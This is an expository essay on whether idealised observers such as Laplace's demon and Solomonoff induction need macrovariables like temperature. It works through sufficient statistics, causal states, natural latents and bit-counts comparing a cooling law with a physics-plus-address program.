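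But as Filan pointed out, the observer is also part of the physical world. Chaos makes each ball's later path depend very finely on where the others started, so in a sense the balls measure one another extremely well. Why doesn't the observer end up with an equally good measurement? Wentworth allowed that somebody could start out with a perfect record of the table by accident, but people don't seem to. A ball's position is also a poor record of the starting state. Its first 10 bits at step 100 may depend on about a hundred bits of that state, but 10 bits can't contain a hundred. If a later bit is 1 exactly when an odd number of those hundred bits were 1, it gives no information about any one of them.

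Finally, Wentworth gave the counting argument that a demon inside the world has limited memory. According to Wentworth, a human body has too few atoms to encode the state of everything else, unless the rest of the universe has some "extremely simple structure".

*The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) offers a better answer to Filan's question about measurement. It models observers as physical systems in a deterministic world of classical particles. An observer learns about an object by letting it interact with an instrument, and afterwards the observer's own physical state contains the record. To interpret the record, the observer has to know something about the instrument's initial state. If it knows only part of that state, such as the pointer's position but not its momentum, it can learn at most half of the object's variables, even with complete access to its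 own state. No physical process in the model can turn a poorly known instrument into a better known one.

So chaos can create very fine correlations without giving any observer a good measurement. In this deliberately simple model, the observer's limits vary with its resources and with whether it is predicting the future or inferring the past. The limits don't require the observer to be small, and computing power doesn't affect them.

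Gisin would give Filan a more radical answer, by denying that the world is deterministic. A typical real number contains infinitely many bits of information, and Gisin argues that a finite volume of space can hold only finitely many. On his view, the billionth digit of the starting state has no value at first, and gradually acquires one as the dynamics make it more significant. According to *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026), the same state of a chaotic system therefore has several physically possible futures after enough time.

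If this is right, even an empirically omniscient demon needs the concept of energy to forecast the gas, just as the observer with fifty digits does. But the argument assumes that information is finite, which isn't part of classical mechanics. Gisin's version of classical mechanics makes exactly the same predictions as the usual one, so no experiment could decide between them. Gisin also admits that there is no natural point at which the real digits stop.

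### If the universe began simply

Filan replied to the argument from size by asking whether there was a result in thermodynamics that the universe started in a low-entropy state, and suggested that such a state would be easy to encode. Wentworth answered "Not that I know of", and they moved on.

Filan was right about the low-entropy beginning, which is a standard explanation for why gases spread out and ice melts. *Strong Determinism* (Chen, 2022) discusses it under its usual name, the Past Hypothesis. But low entropy doesn't make the microstate easy to encode. The Past Hypothesis is simple to state because it describes a macrostate, and Chen notes that infinitely many microstates fit it. Suppose a gas starts in one corner occupying an eighth of its box. That fixes the first binary digit of each particle's three coordinates but leaves all the other digits undetermined. So this objection doesn't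 refute Wentworth's argument.

It would not survive if the exact microstate had a short description. Suppose the doubling map starts at $\sqrt{2} - 1$, which is 0.01101010… in binary. A short program can produce any number of these digits, even though they look random. An observer who knows the program can predict the state at every future step without measuring anything. Gisin says such numbers contain only finite information, because their Kolmogorov complexity is finite.

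An observer with unbounded computing might find the program by itself. It can run all the programs of at most 30 bits side by side until one produces the fifty binary digits. There are about two billion such programs, but about $10^{15}$ possible strings of fifty binary digits. If the digits were random, the chance that any of these programs would produce them is at most about one in 500,000, so a match would be good evidence that the digits had come from the program.

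If the digits are random, forecasting each extra step requires measuring one more digit. But if a short program produces them, the observer usually needs only enough digits to identify the program, and can then forecast as far ahead as it likes. An observer with little computing power would see no pattern in the same fifty digits and would still give the next one even odds of being 0 or 1. Unlimited computing can therefore overcome a limit on precision, but only if the unmeasured digits follow from something simple.

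This might be true of the whole universe. As *Law without law* (2017) describes, if the initial quantum state and the laws are both simple, a short program can specify the present state by giving the initial state, the laws and the time since the Big Bang, though running it would take an immense amount of computing. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (2015) cites a similar result by the physicist Wojciech Zurek. When a simple rule acts repeatedly on a simple state, the state's complexity grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, because describing the later state mostly requires giving that number. Even in Planck times (about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds each), the age of the universe is a number with only about 200 binary digits. A human brain could store that easily, so Wentworth's argument from size would fail.

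In a classical universe like this with a single history, the observer could calculate everything that happens and search for the place where somebody has exactly its own memories and measurements. If there were only one such place, it could read off the velocity of particle 57 and would need the energy no more than Laplace's demon does. However, Chen thinks a law giving the exact starting state of a classical universe would generally be far too complicated to be plausible.

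Chen's realistic example of such a simple beginning is a version of many-worlds quantum mechanics. It replaces the Past Hypothesis with an equally simple law that picks out one exact initial quantum state, roughly an even mixture of all the states that the Past Hypothesis allows. Only one history is then possible, and a demon could deduce all of it from the laws alone. No experiment could confirm this law, because rival theories without it make the same predictions. An unbounded reasoner could find the description, but would have to choose it over its rivals for its simplicity.

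Even then, the reasoner could not tell what would happen next in the box in front of it. The single history contains many branches, and every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in one of them. Chen points out that observers would still be uncertain about which branch they were on, so their predictions would remain probabilistic. Particle 57 presumably has different velocities in different branches consistent with what the reasoner has seen so far. To predict the velocity it will find, the reasoner would again have to use the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which requires knowing the energy of the gas.

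## Summaries that lose no predictive information

To forecast the distant future of a gas, an observer with imperfect instruments can forget everything it measured except the energy, and the forecast will be just as good. Summaries like this also exist for coin tosses, strings of symbols and many other kinds of data. Suppose somebody has data $x$ and wants to learn about an unknown quantity $\theta$. A summary $T(x)$ is a *sufficient statistic* for $\theta$ if it keeps everything the data reveal about $\theta$. In symbols,

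$$P(x \mid T(x), \theta) = P(x \mid T(x)).$$

Given the summary, the remaining details of the data have the same probabilities whatever $\theta$ is, so they provide no further evidence about $\theta$.

### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times. The probability of heads, $\theta$, is unknown but fixed, and the tosses don't affect one another. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences but only 11 possible head counts, from zero to ten. A sequence with $k$ heads has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{10-k}$, whatever order the heads come in.

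Seven heads and three tails can come in 120 orders, all equally likely whether the coin is fair or badly bent. Someone told only that ten tosses gave seven heads could write seven H's and three T's on cards, shuffle them, and get a sequence exactly as informative about the coin as the real one.

A Bayesian observer starts with a probability for each possible bias and multiplies it by the probability of the data under that bias. Two sequences of ten tosses with the same number of heads are equally probable under each bias, so they lead to the same forecast. If every bias starts out equally likely, the probability that the next toss is heads after $k$ heads in ten tosses is $(k+1)/12$, or two thirds after seven heads. An observer who was certain at the start that the coin was either fair or two-headed would answer one half instead. Learning the order of the tosses would not change either observer's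 forecast.

The summary saves more memory as the data grow. A million tosses take a million bits to record, while the count takes 20. But an observer with unlimited memory doesn't need to save memory. It can keep the whole sequence and make exactly the same forecast, because it can compute the count from the sequence whenever it likes. Its forecast would get worse if it could no longer recover the count, but replacing the sequence with the count wouldn't make the forecast more accurate.

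A statistic is sufficient only for a particular target and under particular assumptions. We can't tell from the number of heads whether the third toss was heads. And if the coin might have bent further during the experiment, seven heads followed by three tails would lead to a different forecast than three tails followed by seven heads.

Some data have no short sufficient statistic. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a theorem by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois about repeated, independent measurements of the same thing. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the mean and standard deviation of the readings are sufficient, however many readings there are. The theorem shows that, under mild conditions, sufficient statistics of a fixed size exist only for one class of probability distributions, the exponential family, which also includes the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. If the errors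 instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces huge errors far more often, an observer must keep every reading to avoid losing information, although it can forget their order. More computing power wouldn't help, because this limit comes from the distribution of the errors.

### Histories with the same future

In many processes, unlike coin tossing, what happens next depends on what has just happened. *Computational mechanics*, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues began to develop in 1989, finds sufficient statistics for these processes by sorting histories according to what they imply about the future. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same *causal state* if

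$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

for every possible future. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes causal states as "minimal sufficient statistics for prediction". They are minimal because merging any two of them would lose something.

One example is a machine that prints zeros and ones. After a 0 it always prints a 1, and after a 1 it tosses a fair coin. It never prints two zeros in a row, but that still leaves about $9.3 \times 10^{20}$ possible histories of length 100. Only the last symbol affects the probabilities of what comes next, so these histories fall into two causal states, one for those ending in 0 and one for those ending in 1.

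*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) calls this the Golden Mean Process. (With each extra symbol, the number of possible histories grows by a factor close to the golden ratio, about 1.618.) In the long run a third of the symbols are zeros, so recording the causal state takes

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}$$

on average. Recording all 100 symbols would take about 67 bits, even with the best possible code.

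Later symbols carry only about 0.25 of the state's 0.918 bits. This is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the future, and for this process it equals 0.918 minus the two thirds of a bit of fresh randomness that each new symbol contains on average. Someone who sees only the later symbols often can't tell which state the machine was in, so *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) calls the process "cryptic".

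An observer that remembered the first 99 symbols but not the hundredth would often predict the next symbol less accurately than one that remembered only the hundredth. If the 99th symbol was 1, the hundredth could have been 0 or 1, so the first observer would have to give the next symbol a one-in-four chance of being 0.

The last symbol isn't always enough to identify the causal state. In the Even Process, a related example, the ones between two zeros always come in even numbers, so a 0 can come next only if the number of ones since the last 0 is even. There are again two causal states, but no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell them apart, because a run of ones can be any length. Other processes have infinitely many causal states, so a summary that loses no predictive information may not be small.

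Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield set out the full theory in *Computational Mechanics* (2001) and proved that causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that predicts as well as the complete histories do. Any other grouping that predicts as well only subdivides the causal states (apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero) and takes at least as many bits to record. An observer with unlimited memory can keep every history separate, which is the finest grouping.

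The definition of a causal state doesn't involve computation. The Golden Mean Process has the same two states for everyone who sees the symbols and knows the rule, and one could reconstruct them from an unbounded observer's forecasts by grouping the histories that get the same forecast. The preference for the coarsest grouping is an appeal to Occam's razor, and it's hard to see why an observer with unlimited memory should share that preference.

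### Temperature as a causal state

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, apply this theory to an old dispute about entropy and temperature. On one view, which they associate with the physicist E. T. Jaynes, entropy measures how little somebody knows about the molecules. They object that this absurdly implies an ice cube melts because the person watching it has become ignorant enough. But macrovariables don't seem to be purely features of the world either. If they were, there ought to be one correct set, yet physicists can successfully describe the same fluid by a few overall quantities or by its density at every point.

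Their solution starts with whatever the observer can measure and wants to predict. Each possible reading corresponds to a group of microstates. If past readings would improve a forecast based on the present ones, the observer adds variables until the past readings no longer help. For example, predicting where a particle moving at constant velocity will be next requires its velocity as well as its current position. A magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was in before, but an observer who measures its magnetisation doesn't need to know that history.

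Sometimes the observer can drop a variable instead. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules are the same at both ends. If an instrument recorded which end was pointing up, its readings would be as random as coin tosses, and the observer could ignore them without losing any predictive information.

At the end of this process, the observer has the causal states of its own readings, and Shalizi and Moore argue that these are exactly the good macrostates. The pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium are already good macrostates, because once their present values are known, their past values wouldn't improve a forecast of their future ones. "Nature has no preferred questions", they write, so the observer decides what to measure and predict, and the dynamics then determines the macrostates.

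They also compare how well energy and microstates predict their own futures. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, the energy still fluctuates slightly, and specifying it takes 33.3 bits. With readings a millisecond apart, 28.9 of those bits, or 87%, help predict later readings. Specifying the microstate takes $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits, and only half of them help even when readings are a nanosecond apart, while almost none would help over a millisecond.

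The comparison assumes limited precision, though, because a finite number of bits can't specify exact positions and velocities. The energy has no such advantage for Laplace's demon, which knows the exact microstate.

If the demon has to predict microstates, its causal states are the microstates themselves, because under reversible laws two different microstates never have the same future. If it only has to predict the density of the gas in each part of the box, it must still distinguish a gas that will stay spread out from its velocity-reversed copy, which has the same temperature but will gather in a corner. The familiar macrostates are causal states for observers who can measure only macrovariables.

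Shalizi and Moore know of no explanation for why temperature is useful for predicting almost everything, while many other macrovariables are useful only for a few materials. Their theory also starts from one observer's measurements, so it doesn't show when observers with different models of the world will arrive at the same summaries.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theory is about different models. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain the data but that isn't itself part of the data, such as the bias of the bent coin. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent $\Lambda$ *natural* over two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets two conditions. The parts must be independent given the latent, which they call *mediation*:

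$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Either part must also be enough to recover the latent by itself, which they call *redundancy*:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Suppose a referee tosses a coin and writes the result in two notebooks, then rolls a separate die for each notebook and writes the number in it. The coin result is a natural latent over the notebooks. It satisfies redundancy because it can be read from either notebook, and mediation because, once it is known, neither notebook gives any further information about the other. The entire contents of the first notebook would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because the first die roll can't be recovered from the second notebook.

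Real examples are usually approximate. Any reasonably large chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the details of distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. When the parts are instead the same gas at two different times, Wentworth and Lorell identify its energy as the natural latent.

In their translation theorem, two observers, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may use different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

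The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from $X_1$ or from $X_2$ and always get the same answer. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two answers are too. Because the answers are always equal, Alice's latent must be independent of itself given Bob's. This is possible only if it has just one possible value once Bob's latent is known, which means that Bob's latent determines Alice's.

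For the other direction, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who knows $X_1$ can't learn more about it from $X_2$. Bob could equally use $X_2$. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each enough to recover it, so it must satisfy redundancy.

The theorem still applies when there are small errors. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch has more heads or tails. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. Someone who has seen one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

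The theorem assumes no limits on anyone's time or memory. Even if Bob were an unbounded observer who kept every detail of $X_1$, Alice's natural latent would still be a function of what he kept. Bob could therefore calculate her latent, but he might never use it.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many minds would use natural latents partly because bandwidth is limited. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel will tend to send the natural latent. They also expect systems to use natural latents if their reasoning has to survive the loss of individual inputs. This second reason concerns unreliable data more than computing, but an observer with unlimited memory could get the same protection by keeping all its inputs.

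It is also unclear how often natural latents exist. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that if an approximate natural latent of a looser, probabilistic kind exists, one of the strict kind does too. They later reported a fatal flaw in it, and the problem is still open. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this result.

### When the state is certain

Laplace's demon is certain of the exact state of the world. The entropy of a variable, which measures how uncertain somebody is about it, is

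$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

The demon assigns probability 1 to one state and 0 to all the others, so the entropy is zero. The same is true for every part of the world and every quantity the demon can calculate from the state.

Let $\Lambda$ be a constant, such as the number 7. It satisfies redundancy because anyone who sees only one of the parts already knows that $\Lambda$ is 7. It also satisfies mediation because $P(X_1, X_2)$ and $P(X_1)P(X_2)$ are both 1 for the actual state and 0 for any other, so the constant is a natural latent.

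The demon can still calculate the temperature, and temperature still meets both conditions. But so does any other quantity with only one possible value, such as the number of molecules in the left half of the box, so the conditions no longer single out temperature. Causal states become trivial too, because there is only one possible history, with one possible future, and so only one causal state.

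The interesting latents return if the demon considers a range of states that the world *could* have been in and gives them probabilities. Suppose the referee's coin came up heads and both dice came up 4. The demon knows this, but it can still work out which latent would be natural over various ranges, treating every state in a range as equally likely:

| Range of states | Number of states | Natural latent |
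|---|---|---|
| Every result of the coin and the dice | 72 | The coin |
| Every result with heads | 36 | A constant |
| Every result in which the dice match | 12 | The coin and the number on the dice |
| The actual result | 1 | A constant |

The actual result belongs to all four ranges, so it can't determine which range to use. Much the same is true of a gas. Temperature is a natural latent over states with many different energies, but if every state in the range has the same energy, there is no uncertainty about temperature for the latent to capture.

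### Who chooses the range?

For an ordinary observer, the range could be every state that fits its measurements. The conversation with Wentworth that Martín Soto published in 2024 leads to roughly this answer. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the position of one particle would have no use for it. Wentworth replied that observers can't choose which macrostates to track, because their instruments determine what they can distinguish. The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas contain nearly everything in their measurements that helps to predict where one particle will be much later. Observers can only choose whether to discard more information.

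Soto concluded that observers with different senses could have different natural abstractions, and Wentworth agreed. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* similarly suggests that aliens who land on Earth might not arrive with human concepts, but would probably pick up some of them if their senses detected some of the same things human senses do.

Wentworth expects the differences to matter less as observers become more capable. In a game where players learn how to win only near the end, a good player would gather information and build general-purpose tools from the start. Many real goals are like this, so capable observers would learn to pick up whatever natural abstractions they turned out to need.

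A commenter objected that Soto had made abstractions sound too dependent on the observer, because the world restricts which summaries work. The commenter contrasted pressure, which a great deal depends on, with the centre of the American population, an example borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can define that centre, but hardly anything else depends on where it is. Soto replied that such restrictions don't guarantee that observers will agree, since two quite different sets of concepts could be useful in the same world.

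This dispute is about observers with limited instruments. If the demon's measurements set its range, the range contains only one state and the demon has no interesting latents. Better instruments may help ordinary observers agree about temperature, but a perfect instrument would remove the uncertainty that makes temperature a natural latent.

The laws of physics might supply a range instead. Ismael argues in *Probability in Deterministic Physics* that a probability measure over all physically possible histories is an indispensable part of a deterministic theory. If so, a demon that knows the complete theory has a range of possible states without being uncertain about anything. It could then recognise temperature as natural relative to that measure. This seems the best way to give the demon natural latents without making it ignorant, but it wouldn't improve the demon's predictions, which need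 only the equations and the actual state.

Somebody could also set the range by asking a question. To answer "What would have happened if the water had started ten degrees warmer?", the demon has to consider states other than the actual one. But the question is about temperature, so the person asking has supplied the macrovariable along with the range.

### Variables that might matter later

It may be unclear which variables the observer will need in future, even after the microstates, the laws and the quantity to predict are fixed. In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) asks whether an observer can always identify these variables in advance.

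A macrovariable sorts microstates into groups. For a system with $N$ microstates, the number of possible groupings is the Bell number $B_N$, which is 15 for four microstates and 115,975 for ten. This number is always finite, so an observer with unlimited computing power can list every grouping. A deterministic system with finitely many states eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself from then on. The observer can follow the system until it repeats and record every variable that was useful for the prediction.

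For a system with infinitely many microstates, no list can include every grouping. Palessandro draws only a limited conclusion from this, because most of these groupings have no apparent physical meaning. The more surprising result concerns a system in which the observer has a complete list of the variables it could ever need.

The system is an endless row of bits, $g_0, g_1, g_2, \ldots$, and the observer has to predict only $g_0$. At each step, a controller either copies one of the other bits into $g_0$ or sets $g_0$ to zero. The other bits never change. If the controller is about to copy bits 2, 5 and 2, the observer needs only $g_2$ and $g_5$ to predict the next three values, and can ignore the other bits the controller might copy later.

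If the controller copies the bits in order, every bit will eventually matter. Palessandro then describes a controller that runs every computer program, doing a little of each in turn. Program $n$ gets its own number as input, and when it stops, the controller copies $g_n$. So $g_n$ will matter if and only if program $n$ stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every $n$. An observer can confirm that a bit matters by waiting until it is copied, but may never learn that a bit doesn't matter this way, as with the billiard ball that may never arrive.

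An observer with unbounded computing can still work out which bits it needs for any given stretch of time. If it also has unlimited memory, it can keep the whole row and predict every value of $g_0$. Its predictions can fail only if it tries to summarise the row. For example, if it discards $g_n$ because program $n$ has been running for a thousand years, and the program then stops, it can only guess the next value unless it has other information about $g_n$. A logically omniscient observer would know which programs never stop and could safely discard their bits, but with unlimited memory it would gain nothing by doing so.

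## Solomonoff induction and the content of its best hypotheses

Solomonoff induction infers from a string of bits what kind of process might have produced it. Unlike Laplace's demon and the observer with fifty digits, it isn't given the laws of physics, and it isn't given the state either. It has no limit on computation, so if it favours hypotheses about temperature over hypotheses about molecules, the reason can't be that molecules take too long to simulate.

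### The method, step by step

Solomonoff induction uses a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and can't erase anything it has printed. Each program gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

The method then runs every program and discards those whose output contradicts the data. To predict the next bit, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 1 next and divides by the total weight of all the remaining programs. In symbols, if $x$ is the data so far and $U(p) = x*$ means that program $p$ prints a string beginning with $x$,

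$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}, \qquad P(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}.$$

(The sum leaves out programs that only add unread bits to the end of a shorter one.)

Suppose only three programs fit the data, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1. If the shortest prints a 0 next and the other two print a 1, the probability of a 0 is 8/11, or about 73%. If a 1 appears, the shortest program is ruled out, and the 12-bit program has two thirds of the remaining weight.

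A program can also use some of its own bits as noise. The hypothesis that a coin is fair corresponds to a short instruction to copy the rest of the program to the output. Any record of $n$ tosses then takes $n$ extra bits. In general, a probabilistic hypothesis of length $L$ that assigns probability $P$ to the data has the same weight as a program of $L - \log_2 P$ bits.

There are infinitely many programs, and their weights can't add up to more than one, so any weighting must give almost nothing to most long programs. A sceptical character makes this point in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The preference for short programs is therefore not a way of saving memory.

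### How many mistakes it can make

Suppose a deterministic program of $K$ bits produces the data, and let $p_t$ be the probability that the method gives to the bit that actually comes at step $t$. The method never discards the true program, so $M(x)$ never falls below $2^{-K}$. The product $p_1p_2\cdots p_n$ can't fall below $2^{-K}$ either. Because $1 - p_t$ is never more than $-\ln p_t$, it follows that

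$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1 - p_t) \le K \ln 2.$$

If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to the wrong bits add up to at most 693, however long the data continue. It can therefore make at most 1,386 predictions that give the wrong bit a probability of one half or more.

If the source is random, the best possible forecast is the true probability of each bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* also bounds the error in this case. If $\mu$ is the true distribution and $K(\mu)$ its complexity, the expected squared distances between the square roots of Solomonoff's predicted probabilities and those of the true probabilities add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Solomonoff proved the first result of this kind 14 years after proposing the method, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes that result as the main justification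 for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

"Long" matters here. A limit of 1,386 bad forecasts guarantees nothing about the first thousand bits.

### Why unbounded computing is not enough

Putnam's argument shows that no program can predict this well. Deciding which programs to discard is the hard part, because no program can always tell whether another will ever print its next bit.

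In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, a reader called gjm describes what such an observer could do instead. At each stage $N$, it runs every program of up to $N$ bits for $N$ steps and forecasts from those that fit the data. These forecasts approach the right value, but the observer never learns how close they are, because some short program that has printed nothing yet may still turn out to fit. Sterkenburg explains that it can't even be sure each forecast is better than the one before, because the forecast is a ratio of two estimates of the kind used for $M(x)$, and the ratio can rise or fall even though the estimates themselves never fall.

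A very good approximation to Solomonoff induction can do much worse than the exact method. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that differ from the exact method only slightly on average, and constructs one that goes wrong only on histories to which the exact method assigns very low probability. If the true environment produces one of those histories, the predictor keeps making errors. In the worst case, total error grows exponentially with the environment's complexity, so ten more bits of complexity allow about a thousand times as much error.

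A logically omniscient observer has none of these problems, since it already knows what every program will print.

### Physics plus an address

The formula for $M(x)$ contains only strings and programs, so any abstraction the method uses must be inside the programs. The method weights many programs instead of picking one, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* stresses that it can predict well without ever identifying the true hypothesis. Whether it relies on temperature therefore depends on which programs have most of the weight.

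One candidate is a program that simulates the whole universe from the laws of physics. To predict a thermometer's readings, the program must also find the thermometer in the simulation. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter makes this the central point of *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), which proposes judging a theory by the length of its laws and initial conditions plus the length of an address that locates the observer.

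To show why the address has to count, Hutter describes what he calls a theory of nothing, a tiny program that prints the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on without end. Its output contains every finite string, including a complete description of our universe, but specifying where that description is takes about as many bits as writing it out.

The address of a person in our universe is short by comparison. Hutter roughly estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 to pick out one person from seven billion. He guesses that a simple program for the known laws of physics would take more, about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might take a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits.

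An address of this kind requires rules for recognising stars, planets and people, and these rules are abstractions. The program could avoid them by giving three spatial coordinates and a time. Even at Planck-scale precision, each of the four numbers takes only about 200 bits for the observable universe, or about 800 in all.

The program still needs a rule for turning the physical state at that place into data. A digital thermometer might store each bit as an electric charge, and a huge number of electron arrangements count as a 1, so even this program maps many microstates to one value. But the program does this only at the end, much as the demon calculates a temperature when somebody asks for one, and never uses the resulting value to predict what happens next.

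The other candidate is a law stated directly over macrovariables, such as the cooling formula $20 + 60e^{-kt}$. A program of this kind doesn't have to represent molecules or specify an address, but it can't predict anything except the cup.

### A thousand temperature readings

Suppose a thermometer in the cup takes 1,000 readings, one every ten seconds for nearly three hours. Each reading is one of 256 values, spaced 0.4 °C apart, so it takes 8 bits to store. The resulting 8,000-bit log is the only data the method has.

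A program that contains the log and prints it is just over 8,000 bits long. There is one such program for every possible continuation, so together they assign equal probability to each of the 256 possible values of the next reading.

The cooling law does much better. Suppose the formula and the instructions for using it take 500 bits. The program also needs four parameters: the starting temperature, the room temperature, the cooling rate and the typical size of the errors. Hutter gives the necessary precision as about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter for $n$ readings, plus a constant. For 1,000 readings the logarithmic term is about 5 bits, so it is reasonable to allow 15 bits per parameter. If the readings scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of one step, coding each error takes about 2.05 bits. The total is about $500 + 60 + 2{,}050 = 2{,}610$ bits.

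| Hypothesis | Fixed part (bits) | Bits per reading | Total for 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the log | A few | 8 | About 8,000 |
| Cooling law, with coded errors | 560 | 2.05 | 2,610 |
| Physics and address, with random errors | 16,800 | 2.05 | 18,850 |
| Physics and address, with every error predicted | 16,800 | 0 | 16,800 |
| A list of every molecule in the cup | More than $10^{25}$ | 0 | More than $10^{25}$ |

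The 500 bits for the cooling law and the 16,000 for physics are guesses, but the gaps are large. The cooling law is about 5,400 bits shorter than the printed log, so it has more than $10^{1{,}600}$ times the weight. The physics program is longer than the log, so even if it predicted every reading perfectly, it would have less weight than a program that copies them out.

Even with only one bit for each of the $6 \times 10^{25}$ positions and velocities, a list of the molecules would have a negligible weight of $2^{-6 \times 10^{25}}$. But an enormous number of different lists lead to the same log, and their weights add up. A program that draws the molecules' starting state at random gets the combined weight of all these lists, so the third row of the table includes bits for the errors in the readings but not for the molecules.

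But such a program has to specify what it draws from. If it starts with the cup, it needs an instruction such as "water molecules with this total energy", and total energy is a macrovariable. If it starts with the early universe, it needs the address.

Without the programs that treat the readings as temperatures following some rule of their own, the programs that print the log would dominate, and the forecast for the next reading would be almost useless. The physics program would overtake them only after about 2,800 readings, or nearly eight hours. Until then, the method would need the macrovariable to predict accurately, even though it has unlimited computation to simulate every molecule.

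With less data, an even cruder summary can do better than the cooling law. A program that expects each reading to be close to the last one might be 200 bits shorter, but it needs about half a bit more per reading to encode its errors, because each prediction includes the error in the previous reading. If we ignore the small drop in temperature between readings, the cooling law overtakes this rule after about 400 readings.

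### When the physics program wins

The log favours the macrovariable because thermometer readings are already summaries. Machinelearning's *Abstracting sensory data in Solomonoff induction*, a wiki page, warns against giving the method so little data. To predict whether the sun will rise tomorrow, the method should receive everything the observer has ever seen, including the brightness of the sun on earlier days and the results of physics experiments, rather than just a row of ones for past sunrises.

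Richer data favour physics because the laws need stating only once. A program that predicts a camera's view of a kitchen needs rules for cooling water, falling spoons, reflected light and burning gas. If each rule takes about as many bits as the cooling law, thirty of them take as many as the laws of physics. The physics program must also specify what is particular to this kitchen, through its address, its initial conditions or coded noise, but so must the thirty rules. Hutter argues similarly for a single fundamental theory, on the grounds that separate theories nearly always share some mathematics, so a program that combines them is shorter than the separate programs put together.

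How much detail the best hypotheses contain depends on the data. Hutter compares the Earth-centred and Sun-centred models of the planets using only the astronomical tables available in 1600. The Sun-centred model needs extra instructions to convert its positions into what people see from Earth, so it is favoured only if it saves more bits elsewhere than these instructions take. Hutter judges that it does, particularly because it is more accurate. Both models describe a planet by its position and ignore what it is made of. Describing its atoms would have taken more bits than it saved in encoding those tables.

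A simple initial state could favour physics even without richer data. Hutter's example is the binary digits of $\pi$, which look random but come from a short program. For a few digits, "fair coin" is the shorter hypothesis, because it needs no instructions for calculating $\pi$. But it needs another bit for every digit, while the program for $\pi$ stays the same length, so the program is eventually shorter.

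If a relatively short algorithm computed the universe's whole history, as *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* suggests, the physics program might be able to calculate every error in the thermometer readings exactly. It would then save 2.05 bits per reading and overtake the cooling law after about 8,000 readings, or 22 hours. If the errors are truly random, it saves nothing and stays about 16,000 bits behind while the thermometer is the only source of data. In a many-worlds universe, the address would also have to specify the branch, which would take about as many bits as coding the errors.

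So macrovariables have the advantage when data are scarce, but may lose it when data are plentiful. Unlimited computing power doesn't change this, because the observer would still need more data to justify the longer program.

### A penalty for slow programs

Solomonoff's weights ignore running time. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an alternative, the *speed prior*, in which slow programs count for less. Its basic postulate, as Schmidhuber (2003) states it in *The New AI*, is that all the data no method can compute within time $t$ should have a combined probability of at most about $1/t$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse this prior and a close relative with a simpler formula:

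$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program.

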